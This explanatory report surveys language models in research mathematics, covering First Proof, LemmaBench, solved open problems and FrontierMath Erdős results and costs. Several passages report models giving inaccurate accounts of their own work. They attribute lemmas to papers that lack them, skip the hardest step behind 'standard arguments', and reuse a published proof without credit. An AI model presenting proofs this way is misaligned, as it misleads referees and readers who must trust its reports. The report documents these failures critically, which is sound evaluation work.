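Problem 3 concerns several coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights that add up to 1. The problem is to find the values of p for which the coins showing heads always have at least a probability p of weighing p or more in total. This condition fails at p = 0.4, for example. With three coins of equal weight, at least two must land heads for their total weight to reach 0.4, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

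The setters themselves had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by linking it to a conjecture from the 1980s about sums of numbers. They suspected that it holds for every p up to 1/3. ProofCouncil missed this link, but it showed that the inequality fails for p above 1/3, apart from 1/2 and 1. It also proved the inequality for two families of fractions, and the referees believed that the result for one of them was new. ChatGPT and the UCLA harness claimed much more. Each based its argument on two lemmas that it attributed to published papers, but the referees could not find any of these lemmas there. They found a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas, and a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's would have settled another open conjecture.

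Abouzaid and colleagues saw that in many of the solutions, the models wrote out routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest one, often citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the result. On problem 4, ChatGPT attributed to one of Guth's own papers a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. A marker who is not an expert, or who reads only part of a proof, may miss the gap when most of the text is correct and the gap is in the step that takes the most expertise to judge.

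The referees found citation problems in nine of ChatGPT's ten solutions. Problem 2 was a variation on a result about paper Möbius bands that its author, Richard Schwartz, had published in 2025. The three successful systems adapted his proof, and two did not cite the paper. ProofCouncil kept Schwartz's labels for points and some of his terminology. The UCLA solution cited older work on the subject but not this paper, and a referee wrote, "it is pretty shocking that mine is not." A journal would probably have rejected such a paper for plagiarism, but it passed in First Proof because the mathematics was correct.

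Some of the work was also original. For problem 5, about the long-run behaviour of a randomly disturbed equation, ProofCouncil found an argument unlike the human one and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. Models found new arguments for problems 3 and 9 too.

Nature reported that the models fell short of top mathematicians. The comparison is loose because First Proof had no human contestants, and each setter had solved only a problem from their own field. Before accepting a problem, the organisers checked that models such as GPT-5.5 could not solve it within 30 minutes, which made the set harder than a random sample of lemmas. But every problem was already clearly stated and had a known proof of at most eight pages, which made the set easier in other respects.

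According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Abouzaid was struck by "how hard it is to check these solutions". Other organisers had the same trouble. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), on a contest with ten number theory problems, describes evaluating large numbers of long proofs as a challenge in its own right.

### The third batch

In October 2026 the organisers tested five systems on ten more problems, this time with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty referees gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness was marked from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct, and lists the results for all five systems. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) names the models used.

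| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, used directly | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The negative marks were meant to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they had no good proof. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank scores 0. A proof with a 60% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average, while one with a 40% chance loses 0.2. Siege left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. In the second batch, it would have lost nothing by guessing.

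Every problem had at least one correct solution. OpenAI's model solved five problems in the first batch and seven in the second, while ProofCouncil went from six to nine. First Proof (2026) reported that each improved by two, which fits the second-batch verdicts only if ProofCouncil gets credit for the problem it lost to server errors. With ten problems in each batch, a rise of two could easily be due to chance, but the longer proofs make it more impressive.

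ProofCouncil, a harness that used GPT-6 Astra, solved two more problems than the model did alone, but it cost $1,888, about 52 times the model's $36. First Proof warned that costs like these could become a barrier to basic research. MerLean, another harness that used GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than the model did alone.

Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. It cost about $2,000, and all its solutions had major errors. The referees judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025. But one harness is weak evidence about open-weight models in general, and First Proof plans to test them separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

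Citations improved but remained a weakness. The referees found them adequate in 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and in 7 of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average mark for exposition, although nearly all of them were correct.

### Lemmas from new papers

First Proof depends on dozens of referees and on mathematicians willing to hold back their results. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) is a test that needs less human work and can be renewed every week. A program collects lemmas from newly posted papers, and a language model adds the definitions and assumptions needed to understand each lemma on its own. Another model then tries to prove the lemma, and a judge, also a language model, accepts or rejects the proof.

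Some of the lemmas are easy. One of Peyronnet and colleagues' examples is to show that if au ≤ b + c log u, where a and c are positive and u is at least 1, then u is at most the greater of e^(b/c) and 4c²/a². If u is at most e^(b/c), there is nothing to prove. Otherwise b is less than c log u, so au is less than 2c log u. Since log u is always less than √u, this gives au < 2c√u, and hence u < 4c²/a². Other lemmas need a page of definitions before a reader can understand the statement.

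GPT-5 had the best score in the first two rounds, proving 12.3% of the lemmas from August 2025 and 29.6% of those from February 2026. GPT-5.5 had the best score on the April 2026 lemmas, proving 40.8%. Because GPT-5's own score more than doubled between the first two rounds, part of the rise must come from changes in the lemmas, the procedure or the way the researchers ran the model.

Scores also depend heavily on the judge. In the April round, GPT-5.5 accepted 40.8% of its own proofs, while Gemini 3.1 accepted 65.8% of the same proofs. Gemini's own proofs scored 30.8% with GPT-5.5 as judge and 69.2% with Gemini as judge, so each model scored higher than the other when it was the judge. Peyronnet and colleagues used the strictest judge for their main results. In February they also tried having the judge check every step and reject the proof if any step failed, which cut GPT-5's score from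 29.6% to 15%. They considered this too severe because the judge rejected proofs for slips that a human reader would ignore.

Mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs from the first round and agreed with 67% to 83% of the judges' acceptances, depending on the model, so at least one in six accepted proofs was wrong. The later rounds had no human check. The 40.8% figure is therefore a rough estimate for GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may do considerably better.

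## Open problems solved with language models

Unlike the problems in First Proof, which all had human proofs before any model attempted them, open problems have no known proof. The first successes therefore came on questions where a short program could score the model's output. In 2025 models began to help with full proofs, and between May and December 2026 they settled several of the best-known questions in mathematics. Human contributions ranged from choosing the question to months of expert guidance.

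### Better constructions, 2023 to 2025

Google DeepMind published FunSearch in December 2023. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Yang-Hui He (2026) lists it as one of two systems with which language models began to do mathematics. One problem it was applied to extends the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, on every feature, they are all alike or all different. The largest collection without a set has 20 cards. With eight features there would be 3⁸ = 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

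The researchers wrote a program that goes through the cards in order of priority and keeps each one that does not complete a set. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. Another program ran each version, counted the cards it kept, and passed good versions back to the model to improve. This program discarded the bad versions, so most of the model's attempts could be worthless without doing harm. The search produced a better example but no proof that 512 is the maximum.

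AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, uses the language model Gemini to rewrite whole programs, sometimes hundreds of lines long. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Terence Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and two DeepMind mathematicians tried it on 67 problems in the first half of 2025. It improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other 8. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have got any one of these results in a few months, but the team needed a day or two for each, often in fields they did not know well.

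In one case, AlphaEvolve helped mathematicians discover a structure they were not looking for. In October 2025 Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three colleagues were looking for pairs of orderings of a pack of cards that make a certain measure of complexity as large as possible. After running overnight, AlphaEvolve had written about 50 lines of code that produced examples. Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. The group studied the short version and found that the orderings lying between such a pair form a high-dimensional cube, a structure that specialists had overlooked for 50 years.

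### Proofs worked out in conversation

Programs cannot easily score an incomplete proof, so in 2025 a mathematician usually did the scoring. Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied a question about a method that Yurii Nesterov proposed in 1983 for finding the lowest point of a function. The method takes larger steps downhill if its previous steps were large. This makes it fast, but nobody had proved that it eventually settles at the bottom instead of swinging back and forth around it.

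ChatGPT kept giving Ryu wrong proofs with useful steps in them. Ryu checked each proof and put the correct parts into the next prompt. After about 12 hours of work over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version, and a few days later he had the full result. He thought it was good enough for a top optimization journal, though not especially creative or complicated.

Ravi Vakil of Stanford and two colleagues gave a simple case of their problem in algebraic geometry to a system built on Gemini. Its proof showed them a structure they had not seen, which they used to work out how a much more general argument should go. They then sketched that argument and had the model fill in the details. Vakil regarded the first proof as the important step and asked whose idea the result was.

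### The first Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them. The list gave AI companies hundreds of short, precise questions to try. By September 2026, Yang-Hui He credited two systems, Harmonic's Aristotle and DeepMind's Aletheia, with resolving 13 of about 700 questions. That figure overstates how much of the mathematics was new, because in the DeepMind study he cites for it, the model found existing solutions in the literature for eight of the 13 and apparently new ones for only five.

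Early successes were also hard to judge because it was unclear whether the solved problems mattered and how hard people had tried to solve them, questions Epoch AI raised in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. Generations of specialists may have tried and failed to solve an Erdős problem, or hardly anyone may have looked at it. Epoch AI therefore collected problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and for which a program can check a proposed solution. By autumn 2026, ten of the 49 had been solved, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI. One concerned M₂₃, a group with 10,200,960 elements. It was the only one of the 26 sporadic groups for which nobody had found a polynomial whose roots have exactly that pattern of symmetry.

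### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 a model disproved a conjecture that many mathematicians had seriously tried to settle. The conjecture concerns how many pairs can be exactly 1 apart among n points in the plane. With four points, the maximum is 5 of the 6 pairs, when the points form two equilateral triangles with a shared side. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than n. More exactly, he conjectured that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the maximum stays below n to that power once n is large enough.

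An unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which says that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows more slowly than n raised to any fixed exponent above 1. The model found arbitrarily large sets of points that exceed this bound for one such exponent. In comments OpenAI published, the combinatorialist Noga Alon said he was surprised that the conjecture was false and described the tools as fairly sophisticated ones from algebraic number theory. Specialists in this kind of geometry had seldom used them.

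People chose the question and checked the answer. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* says the model was responding to a straightforward query, and that a top journal would probably have accepted the proof from a human. Nine outside mathematicians verified it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). Quanta Magazine calls it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and says human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Others used it to settle further questions, including one group that disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which concerns how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have.

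The model may not have needed any ability that was unavailable to the public. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* reports that the mathematician Xiao Ma got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. However, outsiders do not know every detail of how Ma or OpenAI prompted the models, and Ma already knew that the conjecture was false, which is a considerable hint.

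### The Jacobian conjecture

The next major result, which anyone who can multiply can check, concerns a conjecture about polynomial maps. These maps move each point to a new one by formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one polynomial map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and a second, from (x, y) to (x, y − x²), moves every point back.

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point, with a minus sign if it also produces a mirror image. If one polynomial map reverses another, their determinants at corresponding points multiply to 1. Since both determinants are polynomials, they must be nonzero constants. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether the converse holds, meaning that every polynomial map with a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant can be reversed by another polynomial map.

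The answer is yes for one variable, because a polynomial with a constant slope has the form ax + b. With more variables, a nonzero determinant guarantees only that nearby points go to different places. A counterexample would have to send points that are far apart to the same place while keeping the determinant constant everywhere. Stephen Smale put the conjecture on his 1998 list of 18 problems for the coming century.

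On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample that the company's model Claude Fable 5 had found. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reproduces the post. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

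The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. It is the determinant of a 3 × 3 matrix containing the rate of change of each of the map's coordinates with respect to x, y and z. When the determinant is multiplied out, all the terms in x, y and z cancel. At the point (1, −1, 5), for instance, the rows of the matrix are (−1, 1, 0), (−6, 4, 0) and (−7, −3, −1). Since the last column has only one nonzero entry, the determinant is −1 × ((−1) × 4 − 1 × (−6)) = −1 × 2 = −2.

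A symmetry shortens the general calculation. If x is multiplied by t, y is divided by t and z is divided by t², then the three outputs are multiplied by 1/t², 1/t and t. This leaves the determinant unchanged, so calculating it for x = 1 is enough to cover every point where x is not 0. The remaining points follow by continuity.

Yet the map sends three different points to (0, 2, 0):

| Starting point | 1 + xy | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
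|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 5) | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −1 + 0 + 3 = 2 | 2 + 3 − 5 = 0 |
| (−1, 2, 8) | −1 | −8 + 8 = 0 | 2 − 24 + 24 = 2 | −2 − 6 + 8 = 0 |
| (0, 2, −16) | 1 | −16 + 16 = 0 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 |

An inverse of this map would have to send (0, 2, 0) back to all three points, which no map can do, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates and leave them unchanged. In two dimensions it was still open in autumn 2026.

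Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, had suggested the problem to Alpöge, who ran the model during the football World Cup final. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, that someone had already checked the result in Lean by the time he woke the next morning. Andrew Blumberg, one of the First Proof organisers, considered a single counterexample a much smaller achievement than a proof of the conjecture would have been. A proof would have had to explain why the conjecture holds for all polynomial maps, whereas this formula gives only one map for which it fails.

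### The ten results of August

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of Astra, its next major model. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), all ten problems had been open for at least a decade. The results were:

- new upper bounds on how densely equal spheres can fill space in high dimensions
- exponentially better limits on the size of error-correcting codes
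- a group that is not "sofic", meaning that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate it
- a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, by which certain groups are uniquely determined by an algebra built from them
- new lower bounds on the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant
- a proof that the chance of winning many copies of a two-player quantum game at once falls exponentially with the number of copies
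- a proof that finding even a rough approximation to the nearest point of a lattice is hard
- a proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture
- a much higher lower bound for a problem about colouring networks without creating a triangle of one colour
- results on two conjectures about networks that avoid given patterns

Ehrhart's conjecture is the easiest to picture. In the plane, a convex shape has area at most 4½ if its centre of gravity is a grid point and its interior contains no other grid point. The triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2), whose centre of gravity is (0, 0), has exactly this area. Eugène Ehrhart had proved the planar case himself. The model found the maximum volume in every dimension.

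OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes all the mathematical arguments to the model. Staff used the same model to turn the arguments into 249 pages of manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, which does not include problems the model failed to solve. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on each.

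The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Alpöge gave the ten problems to Claude Fable 5, which was already public, and it solved five of them within a day. He used a generic prompt and cut off the model's internet access. Fable and Astra found essentially the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture, so it is unlikely that Fable had seen Astra's proofs. A public model could therefore have produced at least half of the August results if someone had asked it to, though Alpöge had the advantage of knowing which ten problems to try.

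Some of these problems may have been easier than they seemed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Scientific American that a reputation for difficulty can discourage people from working on a problem, so that an easy solution goes unnoticed. He expected models to find more such solutions. This explanation fits the result on quantum games less well. Henry Yuen had worked on that problem for a couple of years as a graduate student, and in 2016 he proved a weaker version in which the chance of winning falls more slowly. He had always meant to return to it, and a month before OpenAI's announcement he tried GPT-5.5 on it, but the model made little progress. Astra's proof starts where his paper ended and adds techniques from other fields.

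In August, an internal Claude model at Anthropic proved that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which means, roughly, that one can describe it everywhere by three complex coordinates that fit together smoothly. The question had been open for about 80 years. Yang-Hui He reports that the proof is about 120 pages long and that Claude then translated all of it into Lean.

### The October release

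On 28 August OpenAI began training a new internal model. By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. These included the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 6 October the company published hundreds of results at once.

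Reports of the release give different totals, mostly because they count different things. OpenAI grouped the papers by problem, and many groups contain more than one.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 | problems OpenAI gave the model | TechSpot |
| 372 | groups of papers on 6 October | TechSpot |
| 377 | results, in an account from November | Torres |
| 381 | the group number of the Poincaré papers of December | Go Check Yourself |
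| 722 | papers on 6 October | TechSpot |
| 719 | papers in a count from the same week | Signal Desk |

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the correct totals for the day of release, 722 papers on 372 problems. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) gives the number 377 in a summary of Quanta Magazine's coverage. This is most likely a later count, since OpenAI kept adding to the collection. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) shows that the numbering had reached 381 by early December. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) gives 719 papers instead of 722 and mentions that OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, which probably explains the difference.

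*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed the model fully solved only 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples like the one to the Jacobian conjecture. Most were general proofs, which are harder to check.

Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, notes that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. People selected the problems and wrote the prompts, but in most cases nobody steered the model towards a proof.

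Checking lagged behind the papers. OpenAI had Lean proofs for the main results of 300 of the 719 papers (42%). It withdrew three papers and had to repair 14 others within days, though Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. Finding errors in the papers without a Lean proof was left largely to mathematicians outside the company.

Some of the results were major. Number theorists use the zeta function and its relatives, the L-functions, to study how primes are distributed. They can use L-functions to determine, for example, whether primes ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9 are equally common in the long run. The answers depend on the functions' zeros, the inputs at which they equal 0. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a proof in the October release that rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros extremely close to 1 that would badly distort the distribution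 of primes. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal, who had spent decades on this question, called the proof "quite emotional".

The same release contained a proof of the generalized quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed limit less than 1. The result also rules out Landau–Siegel zeros. A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which is more precise, took six more weeks.

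### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly ½. This matters because the zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate, called the logarithmic integral. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, while the estimate is about 78,628, a difference of about 130. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, the difference at this point can be at most about 550, and a similar limit applies however far one counts.

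On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 11, 21, 31. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted of 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines. There was no paper for people to read because, Alpöge explained, written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the next day that the files prove the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it.

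Alpöge, an expert in number theory, spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts at the Riemann proof. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A typical October result needed only one prompt and a few hours of computing. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do once it has a question, while the Riemann proof shows what an expert and a model can achieve together. The Lean files don't show which ideas were Alpöge's and which were Claude's.

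Five days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the same proof in about 76,000 lines, down from 17 million. Most of the original lines were not needed for a computer to check the proof, but mathematicians still lack a complete written account of it.

### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the permanent that had been open since the late 1970s. For the 2 × 2 square of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger squares, both formulas still have one product for every way to choose a number from each row without using a column twice, and only the determinant has minus signs.

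A 20 × 20 square has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts that reduce the work to a few thousand multiplications. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut over ordinary numbers, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the square. One of OpenAI's August results had addressed the same problem, but it gave a lower bound for formulas of only the order n⁴/log n.

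Scott Aaronson reported that both proofs came with Lean versions (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the year's most important result in computational complexity, "for now" (*VP ≠ VNP*, November 2026).

### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

Topologists treat two spaces as the same if there is a matching between them that is continuous in both directions. A stricter test requires the matching to be smooth in both directions, without creases or corners. The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions held that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. Michael Freedman had settled the continuous version in 1982, and Grigori Perelman had proved the original, three-dimensional conjecture in 2002 and 2003.

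In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which can be matched continuously with the ordinary sphere but not smoothly. Proving that no smooth matching exists is difficult, because trying many without success is not enough. The proof needs a quantity that every smooth matching preserves and that differs between the exotic and ordinary spheres.

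The papers do this in two ways. One way uses monopoles, which are solutions of certain equations from physics. The other uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined in earlier work on four-dimensional spaces. Morrison, who now works on Lean, was delighted that the second proof followed a programme they had helped to develop. So people began contributing to that proof years before OpenAI gave its model the problem.

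Only the monopole proof has a Lean version (Morrison, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026). According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof establishes that one exotic sphere exists, while the papers argue that there are infinitely many. One is enough to disprove the conjecture. Morrison has set up a public plan for translating the lasagna proof into Lean and has invited others to use their own AI systems on it.

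### AI in ordinary papers

The use of AI has also spread beyond famous conjectures, which make up a tiny part of mathematics. The share of new mathematics papers that disclosed AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% by August and about half by late November, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026).

These figures count disclosures, so part of the increase may come from authors being more open. In June, 16 mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration, which calls on researchers to say when they have used AI. A disclosure can cover anything from help with a literature search to a complete proof. Ben Green of Oxford, for instance, obtained an elegant reformulation of the proof about Landau–Siegel zeros by talking to Astra. He posted it and stated that "no human originality is claimed".

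## How often models succeed, at what cost, and how they fail

A list of solved problems does not give a success rate, because a model that solves ten problems out of twelve produces as long a list as one that solves ten out of a thousand. Mathematicians who want to try a model on their own problems also need to know about its failures and costs, and AI companies have published much less about those.

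### What the announcements leave out

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the written version of a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao turns the claim that AI can do research into a template with blanks: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Two people can agree about every published result and still disagree about AI because they fill in the blanks differently.

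Tao's complaint is that people have gathered little of the evidence under controlled conditions. He lists four weaknesses, and Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth:

- People announce successes and keep quiet about failures. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, the blogger Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without finding a solution.
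- Costs often remain secret or unclear. In the announcement that thezvi quotes, OpenAI put the tokens needed for the August solutions at roughly $2,000 in total. Willison took this to be the cost of each solution, which would make the total ten times as high.
- Outsiders often cannot tell how much people helped. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October results, according to Leech and colleagues.
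- A solution may overlap with earlier literature. At one extreme, the model repeats a proof from its training data. At the other, it combines known techniques in a way that counts as research.
- Few people run different models on the same open problems, so it is hard to say which model is best or when models first became able to solve them.

The few counts that include failures give low success rates. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record AI attempts at Erdős problems. When GPT-5.2 Pro was new, the success rate was one to two percent. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a run in which a proof-searching agent tried all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean. It resolved nine, or 2.5%, but some were parts or variants of a problem, and it unambiguously settled only four whole problems.

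OpenAI did disclose the total number of problems for its October release. The model produced results on 372 of about 4,000, or 9%, and fully solved about 6% by the company's own count. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A success rate depends on how hard the chosen problems are, so it can fall this far without the model getting worse.

OpenAI's published estimate is that each result took three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. That estimate leaves out the problems the model failed to solve. If the model spent as long on each of those, each result took about 32 hours of model time.

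### FrontierMath Erdős

Thomas Bloom had criticised the use of his list of Erdős problems to test AI, partly because many of the problems that models solved were obscure and needed only a small change to a well-known technique. For FrontierMath Erdős, he chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult of the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He included a problem only if a human's solution to it would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

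The model receives each conjecture as a Lean statement and has to prove or disprove it in Lean. It can run programs, delegate work to copies of itself, and consult a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but it has no internet access. It gets one attempt at each problem, and the attempt ends after $300 of computing or 72 hours of work.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the benchmark's first scores on 1 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. All its other attempts used up their budgets.

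The score would have been 4% without a pricing correction. OpenAI had not yet announced Astra's prices, so Epoch AI calculated the model's costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that stopped at a nominal $300 had really used $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore excluded a third solution, which had cost $405 at Astra's actual prices.

That third solution settled the oldest question on the list, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Repeated doubling from 1 makes the largest number half of 2ⁿ, and the best earlier construction reduced it to about 22% of 2ⁿ.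 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if n is large enough.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various changes to the harness. These attempts do not count towards its score, but they show how much the outcome varies. Astra solved five of the problems at least once:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
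|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sets with different totals | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | colouring infinite networks | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | prime factors of sums | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | trees inside networks | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | networks that avoid a pattern | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved the two problems that made up its score in all ten attempts, so those successes were not luck. It solved the other three problems in only four attempts out of ten. It failed in all 172 attempts at 56 further problems, but about three attempts per problem are too few to show that it can't solve them. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

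At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, one solution costs about $10,000 on average. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five problems, or at least $44,000 per problem, although some of that money was spent solving the same problem again.

### Low reliability and fast progress

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), according to Epoch AI's running list. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release. At launch, about two months earlier, the best model had scored 3%.

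Someone with one hard problem and $300 to spend on GPT-6 Astra should expect to fail, and for them the 3% figure is the better guide. In September, Epoch AI described such breakthroughs as "real but still fairly uncommon". The 17 solutions are a better guide to how long problems of this kind will stay open once companies apply their strongest models to them. They are not a 25% success rate, because they come from different systems with no common budget, and the list also counts solutions by humans.

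The launch scores are also weak evidence about the gap between models. A model with a 3% chance of solving each problem would still fail all 68 about one time in eight. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since.

A low score may also reflect the format, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. The proof that disproved the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary text, while a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The shorter proof cited a deep theorem that Mathlib did not contain, so the Lean version had to prove that theorem from scratch. A model that had such an idea halfway through a $300 attempt could easily use up the budget before finishing the Lean proof. Models also get no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, though mathematicians might accept that as a conclusive answer.

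When GPT-6 Astra could write in ordinary language instead of Lean, it solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch for a total of $36. But each of those problems had a known proof of at most 12 pages, which made them easier in one respect, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from Lean.

FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch AI test, doesn't need Lean because it includes only problems whose answers are objects or algorithms that an ordinary program can check. It began with 14 problems. Epoch AI asked the contributors how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of solving each one, and their guesses ranged from one week to ten years. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier versions with known solutions, but they made little progress on the actual problems and sometimes stopped trying after recognising that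 a problem was open.

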